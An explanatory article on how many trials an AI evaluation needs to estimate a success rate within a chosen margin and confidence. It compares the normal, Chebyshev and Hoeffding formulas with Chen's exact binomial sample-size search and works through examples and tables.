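# How many trials an AI evaluation needs: exact sample sizes for estimating a success rate

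## What a margin of error and a confidence level promise

Evaluators usually test an AI model by giving it tasks, grading each attempt as a success or a failure, and reporting the share of successes. That share depends partly on luck, since the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An evaluator who wants to report a success rate, such as 70%, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence needs 391 runs if they know nothing about the model in advance. *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2007) computes this number directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. Quicker formulas give numbers that are slightly too small or much too large. Explaining why they differ requires a precise definition of "within 5 points at 95% confidence".

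### Trials, rates and the binomial formula

A trial is one attempt at one task, as defined in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body once known as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the word the same way. Both recommend running several trials per task because outputs vary. The International Network notes that outputs can differ even when the model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words) is zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests.

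The success rate, p, is the probability that one trial counts as a success. A success is whatever event the evaluator chooses to count. In a red-team test, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, it may be a harmful response. The evaluator can't observe p directly, but can calculate the observed rate, p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of successes in n trials.

If the trials are independent and share the same p, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

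P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of different orders in which k successes and n − k failures can occur.

An evaluator runs ten trials of a model whose true success rate is 0.7, with fair tasks, perfect grading and no crashes. The evaluator hopes for an observed rate within 15 points of the truth, strictly between 0.55 and 0.85, which means 6, 7 or 8 successes. The formula gives these counts probabilities of 0.200, 0.267 and 0.233, which add up to 0.700. In the other 30% of cases, the evaluator reports a rate of 50% or lower, or 90% or higher, despite having made no mistake.

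More trials make such misses rarer, but slowly. With 20 trials, the same model scores 12 or fewer about 23% of the time, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be just sampling noise. Even with 391 trials, about 3% of evaluations of this model would miss its true success rate by more than 5 points. No finite number of trials eliminates these misses, and a confidence level is a limit on how often they may happen.

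### The requirement

Before running any trials, the evaluator chooses a margin of error and a confidence level. The margin, ε, is the largest acceptable gap between the observed success rate and the true one. It is absolute here, so a margin of 5 points around 70% means 65% to 75%, whereas a relative margin of 5% would mean 66.5% to 73.5%. The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the required probability that the gap will be within the margin, and δ is the allowed probability that it won't. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

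Chen then states the problem as follows. Find the smallest n such that

P(|p̂ − p| < ε) > 1 − δ  for every p in [a, b]

where [a, b] is the range of success rates that the evaluator considers possible. With no prior knowledge, the range is [0, 1].

The probability on the left is the coverage. It depends on n, ε and p, and we can compute it by adding up binomial terms, as in the ten-trial example, where it was 70.0%. Both inequalities are strict, so if p is 0.70 and the margin is 0.05, an observed rate of exactly 0.65 is a miss. When n is small, counting these boundary values as misses can change the coverage a great deal.

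The observed rate in the formula is random because it depends on the outcomes of the trials, but the model's success rate under stated test conditions is fixed, though unknown. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, illustrated this difference in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) with the 1,000th decimal of π. He did not know its value, but it was fixed, so he argued that it made no sense to treat it as a random variable.

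### Why "for every p"

The trouble with the requirement is that coverage depends on p, and p is the thing the evaluator is trying to find out. Here is the coverage of ten trials with a margin of 15 points, for five possible success rates:

| Success rate p | Successes that land within the margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4, 5, 6 | 65.6% |
| 0.55 | 5, 6 | 47.2% |
| 0.70 | 6, 7, 8 | 70.0% |
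| 0.80 | 7, 8, 9 | 77.2% |
| 0.90 | 8, 9, 10 | 93.0% |

An evaluator who guesses that the model is very good and plans with p = 0.9 will find that ten trials give 93% coverage, which may seem safe enough. If the model is in fact middling, coverage is closer to 65%. The choice of ten trials would then rest on a guess about the very rate the evaluation is supposed to measure. This is why the promise must hold "for every p in [a, b]", with enough trials whichever rate in that range is the true one. An evaluator with solid grounds for a narrower range, say 0.9 to 1, may use it and will usually need fewer trials, but the promise then holds only if the success rate really lies in that range.

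Coverage falls to 47.2% in the 0.55 row because observed rates of 0.4 and 0.7 both lie exactly 15 points away, and the strict inequality excludes them. If p is slightly above or below 0.55, one of them counts again and coverage rises to about 63%. These jumps occur because the observed rate can take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which move in and out of the margin as p changes.

For ten trials and a margin of error of 15 points, the lowest coverage at any success rate from 0 to 1 is 47.2%. This is the worst-case coverage, and the requirement above means that it must exceed 1 − δ. Average coverage, a less strict standard, is the mean coverage over a distribution of possible success rates. If all rates from 0 to 1 get equal weight, the average for the same ten trials is 76.8%.

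Statisticians disagree about whether a confidence level should refer to average or minimum coverage. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) sets out the arguments for each. Supporters of the average point out that the minimum may occur at values of p of no practical interest, typically close to 0 or 1, and that many standard methods in other areas, such as the bootstrap, reach their stated level only approximately. They add that when the probability model is only approximate, so is a guaranteed minimum. Supporters of the minimum reply that the binomial distribution is unusual in that one can often be quite sure it is the right model, and that an evaluator can't know whether the true p is a value where coverage is low.

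Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) work on software verification, where engineers estimate the probability that a system fails by simulating it many times. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, they call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level at every p. They object that methods that reach it only on average produce too many wrong results for certain values of p.

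Average coverage can meet the stated level even when coverage falls below it at some success rates. The Wilson interval, a common formula for putting a range around an observed rate, has a stated level of 95% and a mean coverage of 95.3% at 20 trials, according to *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012). But over success rates from 0.01 to 0.99, Thulin finds a minimum coverage of about 93% at 250 trials and still no higher than 94% at 2,000. A shortfall of a point or two may be tolerable, but the average doesn't show it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, accordingly lists the coverage in the worst single test case alongside the overall figure.

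The worst case seems the better standard for choosing a number of trials. The objection that it occurs at uninteresting success rates is reasonable for intervals like Wilson's, whose coverage is poor mostly near 0 and 1, though even those rates matter to a red-team tester looking for rare harmful responses. With a fixed absolute margin, the hard cases are in the middle, as the table shows, and it is not unusual for a model to pass about half its tasks.

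### Choosing n beforehand, and reporting an interval afterwards

Evaluators use the term "confidence" in two different tasks, planning an evaluation and reporting its results. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses the margin of error and the confidence level and solves for the number of trials, n. After the trials, the evaluator uses n and the number of successes, k, to compute a range of success rates.

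*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of AI-generated robot control policies, gave each method ten trials per task. Its 95% interval for 7 successes runs from 0.40 to 0.89, which reasonably reflects how little ten trials reveal. This is an example of reporting, because the study calculated the interval's width at the end and had not set a margin, such as 15 points, at the start.

The margin of error used to plan the evaluation can also be used to report its result, because the observed rate p̂ is within ε of p exactly when p is between p̂ − ε and p̂ + ε. An evaluator who planned for 5 points at 95% and ran all 391 trials can therefore report the observed rate plus or minus 5 points, and this interval has more than 95% coverage whatever p is. When the observed rate is near 0 or 1, a formula that uses the actual number of successes can often give a narrower interval.

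An evaluator can also choose n so that the confidence interval has a certain length on average. Thulin does this for the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose coverage never falls below the stated level. The resulting n depends heavily on a guess at p. For an average length of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, 329 trials are enough if p is 0.05, but his approximate formula gives about 1,577 if p is 0.5. He also warns against reading half the length as a margin of error, since the interval need not be centred on the observed rate. When p is 0.01, for instance, most of the interval lies above it.

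Neyman defined a 95% confidence interval as the output of a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time over repeated samples, whatever that value is. It does not follow that one finished interval, such as 66% to 76%, has a 95% chance of containing p. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a deliberately silly procedure. The procedure takes two independent measurements of some continuous quantity. If the first is larger than the second, it reports the interval from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise it reports an empty one. This is a valid 50% confidence procedure because its interval contains the true value half the time, yet anyone looking at a given interval knows for certain whether it does.

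Sensible intervals for success rates are far better than that, but the same logic applies. The 95% describes the plan before any data are collected. Turning it into a probability about p after seeing the data requires assuming how plausible each value of p was to begin with. People often overlook this and read the 95% as the probability that p lies in the interval they computed. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports this mistake in every population that researchers have studied, including well-educated people with long experience.

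### What the calculation takes for granted

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and have the same success rate, and that the grader is always right.

Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the odds of another. Questions based on the same passage of text can easily be dependent, and they then provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

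Anthropic points out that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. The binomial formula still holds if the evaluator draws a new task at random from a very large pool for every trial, with p as the average success rate over the pool. With a fixed list of questions, it is not obvious what p refers to. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and the two need different calculations.

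Of the ways these assumptions can fail, faulty grading is the one that extra trials do least to fix. In one case that Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but failed the test. In another, the task called for a script without specifying where to save it, but the automatic grader checked only one location. As such tasks are run more times, the observed rate approaches the rate at which the grader passes the model, not the rate at which the model succeeds. The remedy is to compare the grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample, as the International Network recommends. This is best done before spending the budget on trials.

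## Three formulas that give an answer at once

Finding the smallest number of trials that meets this requirement takes a computer program. An evaluator with only a pocket calculator can use one of three formulas, which Chen sets side by side. Each turns a margin ε and an allowed chance of a miss δ into a number of trials. At 95% confidence, they give:

| Margin | Normal: z²/(4ε²) | Hoeffding: ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) | Chebyshev: 1/(4ε²δ) |
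|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 185 | 500 |
| 5 points | 385 | 738 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 18,445 | 50,000 |

For a margin of 5 points, the exact minimum is 391 trials. The normal formula gives six too few, the Hoeffding formula gives nearly twice the necessary number, and the Chebyshev formula gives about five times that number. All three assume the largest possible variance, which occurs at a success rate of 1/2. They differ in how they estimate or bound the probability of a miss.

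### The normal formula

Each trial scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add, so the total score over n trials has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the observed rate p̂ divides the variance by n², so p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 5 percentage points for 100 trials of a model that succeeds half the time.

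The central limit theorem describes the shape of the distribution. As n grows, the gap between p̂ and p, measured in standard deviations, comes to follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The normal formula treats this approximation as exact. On a bell curve, a fraction 1 − δ of the area lies within z standard deviations of the centre, where z is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. The margin therefore has to be at least z standard deviations wide:

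z · √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ ε,  or  n ≥ z² · p(1 − p)/ε²

The evaluator doesn't know p, but p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², which is at most 1/4. Substituting 1/4 for p(1 − p) gives n = z²/(4ε²). For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, n is 3.8415/0.01 = 384.15, which rounds up to 385 trials.

Mattner (2025), in *Teachable normal approximations to binomial and related probabilities or confidence bounds*, traces the corresponding interval, the observed rate plus or minus z estimated standard deviations, to Lagrange in 1776. Mattner calls the limit theorem "hardly interpretable in any practically meaningful way". The theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity, but an evaluation has a finite n. However large n is, the bell curve fits badly when the success rate is close enough to 0 or 1.

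Mattner instead gives a limit on the error. Let σ = √(np(1 − p)) be the standard deviation of the number of successes. The probability that this number falls in any given range differs from the bell curve's figure by at most 0.6379/σ, or by at most 0.3989/σ if p is exactly 1/2. With 385 trials and p = 1/2, σ is about 9.8 and the error is at most 4.1 percentage points. This proves only that coverage at that success rate is at least about 91%. With 9,604 trials, σ is 49 and the error is at most 0.8 points.

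No limit that covers every range of counts can be much lower, because Mattner also shows that for some range the error is at least 1/√(1 + 12σ²), which is 2.9 points for the same 385 trials.

The bell curve can easily err in the unsafe direction, by understating the chance of a miss. For 100 trials, p = 1/2 and a margin of 10 points, or two standard deviations, it puts that chance at 4.6%. Adding up the binomial probabilities of 40 or fewer successes and of 60 or more gives 5.7%. Much of the difference comes from the boundary counts, 40 and 60, which are misses under the strict inequality. Each has a sizeable probability, whereas a single point under a smooth curve has zero probability.

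Slud (1977), in *Distribution Inequalities for the Binomial Law*, proved more generally that when the success rate p is 1/4 or less, the probability of k or more successes is larger than the normal approximation for every k at or above the expected number, np. For success rates between 1/4 and 1/2, this still holds if k is no more than n(1 − p). So a model with a low success rate exceeds its expected number of successes by a given amount more often than the normal approximation predicts. Applying the same result to failures shows that a model with a high success rate falls short by a given amount more often than predicted.

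Some evaluators who have reason to believe p is small run fewer trials by replacing 1/4 with a smaller variance. Chen warns that coverage can then fall far below the stated level. With 1/4, the shortfall is usually modest, and the normal formula gives a good first guess at the exact number of trials, though it doesn't guarantee any particular coverage.

### The Chebyshev formula

The Chebyshev formula uses the variance and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It rests on Markov's inequality, under which the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches *a* or more is at most its average divided by *a*. If runs take 10 minutes on average, at most a fifth of them can take 50 minutes or longer.

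Apply this to the squared gap, (p̂ − p)². Its average is the variance of p̂, so

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) = P((p̂ − p)² ≥ ε²) ≤ p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²)

Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for n gives 1/(4ε²δ). (Chen requires n to be strictly larger than this, which would add one trial to each Chebyshev entry in the table.)

The inequality is named after Pafnuty Chebyshev, but Chen credits the sample-size formula to Bernoulli's theorem. This is presumably because the same step proves the law of large numbers, as in *Tools for Bounding Probabilities* (2020), and Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version of that law, for trials with two outcomes.

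Unlike the normal formula, this one has the stated coverage for every n and p. It also requires only that no two trials are correlated, not that all trials are fully independent, because variances add up whenever there is no correlation between any two trials.

The inequality requires so many trials because it has to hold for every distribution with the given variance, including odd ones in which p̂ either equals p or misses it by exactly ε. In real evaluations, large gaps between p̂ and p are far rarer than small ones. In 2,000 trials of a model with p = 1/2, a margin of 5 points is about 4.5 standard deviations, so the chance of missing by more than that is roughly 1 in 100,000, although the evaluator was willing to accept 1 in 20.

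### The Hoeffding formula

Applying Markov's inequality to a function that grows much faster than the square gives a tighter guarantee. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) presents the standard derivation, whose central trick many people attribute to Sergei Bernstein.

Let X be the number of successes. The observed rate overshoots by at least ε when X ≥ (p + ε)n. For any positive number λ, this happens exactly when exp(λX) ≥ exp(λ(p + ε)n), because the exponential function always increases. Markov's inequality then gives

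P(X ≥ (p + ε)n) ≤ E[exp(λX)] / exp(λ(p + ε)n)

where E stands for the average. Since X is a sum over n trials, exp(λX) is a product of n factors, one per trial. Each factor is exp(λ) with probability p and 1 otherwise. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so

E[exp(λX)] = (p · exp(λ) + 1 − p)ⁿ

Here independence in pairs would not be enough.

The inequality holds for every positive λ, so we may pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Calculus gives exp(λ) = (1 − p)(p + ε) / (p(1 − p − ε)), and substituting this leaves

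P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−n · KL(p + ε, p))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For trials with two outcomes and success rates q and p it is

KL(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL(q, p) is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. For undershoots, applying the same argument to failures instead of successes gives the bound exp(−n · KL(p − ε, p)). The chance of a miss is at most the sum of the overshoot and undershoot bounds.

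In the earlier example of 100 trials with p = 1/2 and a margin of 10 points, KL(0.6, 0.5) is 0.0201. The chance of 60 or more successes is therefore at most exp(−2.01), or 13.4%. The exact chance is 2.8%, so the bound is nearly five times as large.

To get a formula that doesn't involve p, replace the KL term with something simpler that is never larger. As q moves away from p, KL(q, p) starts at zero with zero slope, and its second derivative with respect to q is 1/(q(1 − q)). That is at least 4, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. A curve that starts flat at zero and always has a second derivative of at least 4 must reach at least 2ε² at a distance ε. Hence

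P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), the Hoeffding formula. Its coverage is also at least the stated level for every n and every p.

How much this last step loosens the bound depends on p. The table below uses a margin of 5 percentage points, so 2ε² is 0.005. The last column is ln(2/δ) divided by the KL term, where the 2 comes from allotting half of δ to each side.

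| Success rate p | KL(p + 0.05, p) | Trials from the KL bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0050 | 737 |
| 0.30 | 0.0058 | 638 |
| 0.10 | 0.0122 | 302 |
| 0.01 | 0.0588 | 63 |

At p = 1/2, the simplification adds one trial, bringing the Hoeffding formula's answer to 738. At p = 0.01, it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, because the second derivative falls from about 100 at the start of the interval to 18 at the end, while the formula uses 4 throughout. By symmetry, the excess is just as large at p = 0.99.

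An evaluator with no prior knowledge can't benefit from this, because p might be close to 1/2. An evaluator with good reason to believe that p is at most 0.1 could plan for 302 trials, and the guarantee would hold for every success rate in that range. The KL bound is therefore the better of the two for rare failures.

Near p = 1/2, then, nearly all of the formula's excess over the exact minimum comes from applying Markov's inequality, before any simplification. Part of that excess can be removed by adding certain missing factors to the bounds. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, no one had improved the bounds until Michel Talagrand added these factors in 1995.

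The formula goes by several names. Herman Chernoff published the exponential argument in 1952, though he later credited it to his colleague Herman Rubin. Okamoto cited Chernoff's paper and proved the exp(−2nε²) bound for success rates in *Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities* (1959). Wassily Hoeffding extended it in 1963 to averages of any independent quantities with known upper and lower limits. So Chen calls the formula the Chernoff bound, and Budde and colleagues call it the Okamoto bound.

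### What precision and confidence cost

All three formulas have the square of the margin in the denominator, because the standard deviation of the observed rate is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of trials, and reducing it from 10 points to 1 point takes a hundred times as many.

Extra confidence is much cheaper, except under the Chebyshev formula. For a margin of 5 points:

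| Confidence | Normal | Hoeffding | Chebyshev | Hoeffding ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 385 | 738 | 2,000 | 1.92 |
| 99% | 664 | 1,060 | 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 99.9% | 1,083 | 1,521 | 100,000 | 1.40 |

Cutting the allowed chance of a miss, δ, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 roughly doubles the number of trials in the Hoeffding formula, which depends on δ only through a logarithm. The same change multiplies the Chebyshev number by 50. The Chebyshev formula gives fewer trials than the Hoeffding formula only at confidence levels below about 77%, which few evaluators would accept.

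The ratio in the last column is the same at every margin because dividing one formula by the other cancels ε and leaves 2 ln(2/δ)/z², which depends only on δ. The ε cancels because both formulas, in a sense, use the same bell curve. *Chernoff bounds, and Hoeffding's inequality*, a chapter of teaching notes, applies the exponential argument to a normally distributed quantity with variance σ² and gets an exponent of λ²/(2σ²) for a deviation of λ. With σ² = 1/4, the largest variance a single trial can have, this is 2λ², which is Hoeffding's exponent.

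The normal formula uses the area in the tails of that bell curve, and the Hoeffding formula uses an upper limit on that area, 2 · exp(−z²/2). At z = 1.96, the area is 5% but the limit is 29%, about six times too high, and bringing the limit down to 5% takes 92% more trials. At z = 3.29, for 99.9% confidence, the area is 0.1% and the limit is 0.9%, about nine times too high. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes only 40% more trials, because each extra trial shrinks the limit by the same percentage and the normal formula already gives nearly three times as many trials as at z = 1.96.

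### Where the Hoeffding formula is still useful

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking*, Ngo and Legay (2016) use the formula to decide how many simulations of a hardware or software design to run. They consider an approximate result within stated limits acceptable, since engineers often know the model of the system only approximately.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the statistical methods that such tools use by default. Of the ten tools that let the user set the margin in advance, only two used a method with guaranteed coverage, and both used this formula. Most of the others used some version of the normal approximation.

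The survey nevertheless recommends against using the formula for probabilities. For a margin of 1 point at 95% confidence, the formula requires 18,445 runs, while planning with the Clopper–Pearson interval requires at most 9,701. The recommendation seems right for pass/fail trials. The formula's remaining advantage there is that it requires no computation beyond a logarithm, which is useful for a rough budget but doesn't justify running nearly twice as many trials.

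Many evaluations give partial credit, such as marks out of ten or the share of unit tests that a program passes. The binomial distribution does not apply to these scores. They can follow a distribution of any shape, so the evaluator does not know the probabilities that an exact calculation would add up.

Hoeffding's bound still holds if every score lies between 0 and 1. Mulzer's proof uses the fact that the exponential curve bends upwards, so that between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

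exp(λx) ≤ 1 − x + x · exp(λ)  for x from 0 to 1

Averaging both sides shows that if the mean score on a task is m, the average of exp(λx) is at most 1 − m + m · exp(λ), which is exactly the value for a pass/fail trial with success rate m. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the KL bound holds here too. The mean score can differ from task to task, provided the scores are independent and p is the average of the means.

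For scores on another scale, only the width of the scale matters. *Hoeffding's Inequality*, an online teaching text, states the lemma for any quantity X with mean zero that stays between a and b, namely that E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(t²(b − a)²/8). It leads to

n = (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With marks from 0 to 10 and a margin of half a mark, this again gives 738 trials at 95% confidence.

The Chebyshev formula also covers graded scores between 0 and 1, because their variance can't exceed 1/4, but it gives 2,000 trials for the same margin. Intervals based on the normal approximation can fail badly if the average depends on a rare, very high score. In each experiment, Budde and colleagues simulated a system of this kind 500 times and computed a 95% interval from the observed mean and spread. The interval contained the true average in only about 39% of experiments, because most never produced the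 rare outcome.

For quantities with known limits, they therefore recommend Hoeffding's inequality when the user sets the margin in advance. When the number of runs is fixed, they prefer the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the whole distribution of scores at once. Its interval for the mean is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. But it doesn't reduce the planned number of trials, because in the worst case the two intervals are the same.

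The Hoeffding number can still be far too high for graded scores that cluster together. For a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 738 trials when scores can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, but it would give only 30 if the evaluator knew that all scores would fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Bennett's inequality can use a low variance more directly, but the evaluator usually doesn't know the variance before the trials either. Budde and colleagues point out that Bennett's inequality is strictly worse than Hoeffding's when the variance is set to the safe value of 1/4.

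## Computing the smallest sufficient number exactly

To find the smallest sufficient number of trials, an evaluator has to use the binomial distribution directly. If p were known, the evaluator could simply add up the probabilities of the acceptable counts, as in the ten-trial example. But the promise has to hold for every p, and there are infinitely many values to check. Rahme and Joseph (1998), in *Exact sample size determination for binomial experiments*, judged the direct calculation "almost impossible in practice", because the unknown p determines both which counts are acceptable and how probable each one is.

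Chen answered this remark in 2007 by proving that the lowest coverage occurs at one of a limited number of success rates, which a computer can list in advance. The *Journal of Statistical Planning and Inference* published his method in 2011.

Chen's number can be computed without knowing the true success rate, because it is just enough for the worst possible rate in pass/fail trials. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, call a different number infeasible to determine in practice. Their number would be just enough for the true average of a quantity that may follow any distribution, so it depends on that quantity's true distribution, which is unknown.

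### Why a limited list of success rates is enough

With four trials, the possible observed rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the margin is 30 points and p is 0.35, the observed rate must lie strictly between 0.05 and 0.65, so the acceptable counts are 1 and 2 successes. The acceptable counts change only where p is exactly 0.3 away from a possible observed rate. No such point lies between p = 0.3 and p = 0.45, so the counts are the same if p is 0.40. Below 0.3, a count of 0 becomes acceptable, and above 0.45, a count of 3 does.

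Between those two points, coverage is the probability of 1 or 2 successes in four trials. It rises from 67.6% when p is 0.3 to 69.6% when p is about 0.366, then falls to 66.7% as p reaches 0.45. A curve that rises and then falls is lowest at one of its ends, so only the ends need checking.

The same is true for any number of trials. Suppose the acceptable counts run from g to h, and write B(n, k, p) for the binomial probability of k successes in n trials. As p increases, the probability of landing between g and h changes at the rate

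n · [B(n − 1, g − 1, p) − B(n − 1, h, p)]

The first term is probability entering the range from below, and the second is probability leaving it at the top. The second divided by the first is a constant times (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power h − g + 1, which increases with p. Once more probability is leaving than entering, this remains true for all larger p, so the coverage rises, falls, or rises and then falls. It only falls if the range includes 0 successes, because no probability can enter from below, and only rises if the range includes n successes, because none can leave at the top.

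Coverage jumps at the ends of each stretch, as it did at p = 0.55 in the ten-trial example. At exactly p = 0.45, an observed rate of 0.75 is a miss, but just above 0.45 it is a hit, so coverage rises from 66.7% to 86.7%. The strict inequality can only remove counts at such a point, so coverage there is never higher than immediately to either side. The minimum over the whole range is therefore the minimum over these points.

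This gives Chen's first theorem, that the lowest coverage over success rates from a to b occurs at a, at b, or at a point of the form ℓ/n + ε or ℓ/n − ε, where ℓ is a whole number. Neighbouring points of each form are 1/n apart, so there are fewer than n(b − a) + 1 of each, and fewer than 2n(b − a) + 4 points in total. With 391 trials and no prior knowledge of p, there are fewer than 786 points.

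Chen and Chen (2012), in *Exact Sample Size Methods for Estimating Parameters of Discrete Distributions*, noticed that the proof relies on only two properties of the binomial distribution. As the parameter increases, the probability of any range of counts changes continuously, and it never rises again after falling. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of events in a fixed period, has both properties, so the same method works for it.

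### The search

The algorithm follows directly from the theorem:

1. Choose the margin ε, the allowed chance of a miss δ, and the range [a, b] of possible success rates.
2. Start with n = 2.
3. List a, b, and every point ℓ/n + ε and ℓ/n − ε that lies between them.
4. At each listed p, add up the binomial probabilities of all counts from ⌊n(p − ε)⌋ + 1 to ⌈n(p + ε)⌉ − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
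5. If the smallest of these sums is greater than 1 − δ, stop and report n. Otherwise, increase n by one and go back to step 3.

Relabelling successes as failures and failures as successes changes a success rate of p to 1 − p but leaves the size of every error the same, so coverage at 0.3 equals coverage at 0.7. With no prior knowledge of the success rate, it is therefore enough to check rates from 0 to 1/2, which takes at most n + 2 sums for n trials. For 391 trials and a margin of 5 points, it takes 373 sums of at most 40 terms each.

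Checking the values of p in a good order also saves computation, because a single p with too little coverage is enough to reject n. Accepting n still requires checking the whole list. Chen recommends starting with the points closest to 1/2, where he found that misses are usually most likely. Most values of n that are too small then fail at the first or second sum.

Even one full check takes a lot of computation when the margin is very small. A margin of 0.1 points at 95% confidence takes 960,501 trials, and confirming that this number is sufficient means evaluating about 960,000 sums, most with 1,921 terms. Chen reduces the work with a method he calls recursive bounding. When p increases by 1/n, from one listed point to the next of the same form, the range of acceptable counts moves up by one. It loses its lowest count and gains a new highest one, and the probabilities of the counts in between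 change slightly. About a dozen binomial terms are enough to put upper and lower limits on the total change. If the chance of a miss at one point is known to be well below δ, these limits often show that it is also below δ at the next point, without a new sum. The limits get looser with each step, and when they are too loose to show whether the chance of a miss is below δ, the program computes one sum in full and starts again from there.

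Chen also compares the chance of a miss with δ, instead of comparing coverage with 1 − δ, to reduce rounding error. In 2007, he computed sample sizes for many combinations of margin and confidence level in a few hours and saved them in a file, so those combinations don't need to be computed again.

### An example small enough to do by hand

With a margin of 30 percentage points, the theorem requires checking only a few values of p. The table shows each required value from 0 to 1/2 for four, five and six trials, except p = 0, where coverage is always 100%.

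| Trials | Success rate p | Acceptable counts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0, 1 | 81.9% |
| 4 | 0.300 | 1, 2 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.450 | 1, 2 | **66.7%** |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1, 2, 3 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0, 1 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.300 | 1, 2 | 66.9% |
| 5 | 0.500 | 2, 3 | **62.5%** |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0, 1 | 98.5% |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0, 1, 2 | 90.1% |
| 6 | 0.300 | 1, 2, 3 | 81.2% |
| 6 | 0.367 | 1, 2, 3 | 79.9% |
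| 6 | 0.467 | 2, 3, 4 | **77.5%** |
| 6 | 0.500 | 2, 3, 4 | 78.1% |

The worst case for four trials is p = 0.45. The probability of one success is then 4 × 0.45 × 0.55³ = 0.2995, and the probability of two is 6 × 0.45² × 0.55² = 0.3675. They add up to 0.667.

Suppose the evaluator wants 65% confidence, which is low but suits such a small test. Two trials have a worst-case coverage of 42.0% and three have 44.1%, both too low. Four trials give 66.7%, so the search stops there. If the evaluator then runs a fifth trial as a precaution, the worst-case coverage falls to 62.5%, below the target, and a sixth trial raises it back to at least 65%.

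The table also shows why checking only p = 1/2 is not enough. The variance is largest there, and some textbooks treat it as the worst case for that reason. With four trials, however, coverage at p = 1/2 is 87.5%, more than 20 points above the true minimum. Rahme and Joseph found the same problem in an example with five trials and a margin of 10 points, where coverage is 62.5% at p = 0.5 but 34.6% at p = 0.4. (They count a gap of exactly 10 points as a hit.)

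The error shrinks as n grows but is still present at ordinary sample sizes. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, an evaluator who checked only p = 1/2 would accept 371 trials, but the worst-case coverage with 371 trials is 94.5%.

### The exact numbers against the quick formulas

Chen's results for an evaluator with no prior knowledge of p appear below, next to the numbers from the normal and Hoeffding formulas.

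| Confidence | Margin | Exact minimum | Normal | Hoeffding | Hoeffding ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 points | 101 | 97 | 185 | 1.83 |
| 95% | 5 points | 391 | 385 | 738 | 1.89 |
| 95% | 1 point | 9,651 | 9,604 | 18,445 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 10 points | 171 | 166 | 265 | 1.55 |
| 99% | 5 points | 671 | 664 | 1,060 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 1 point | 16,601 | 16,588 | 26,492 | 1.60 |
| 99.9% | 10 points | 276 | 271 | 381 | 1.38 |
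| 99.9% | 5 points | 1,091 | 1,083 | 1,521 | 1.39 |
| 99.9% | 1 point | 27,101 | 27,069 | 38,005 | 1.40 |

The normal formula gives too few trials in every row, but never by more than 47. An evaluator who switches from it to the exact number needs only about 4% more trials at most, and less than half a percent more for a margin of 1 point.

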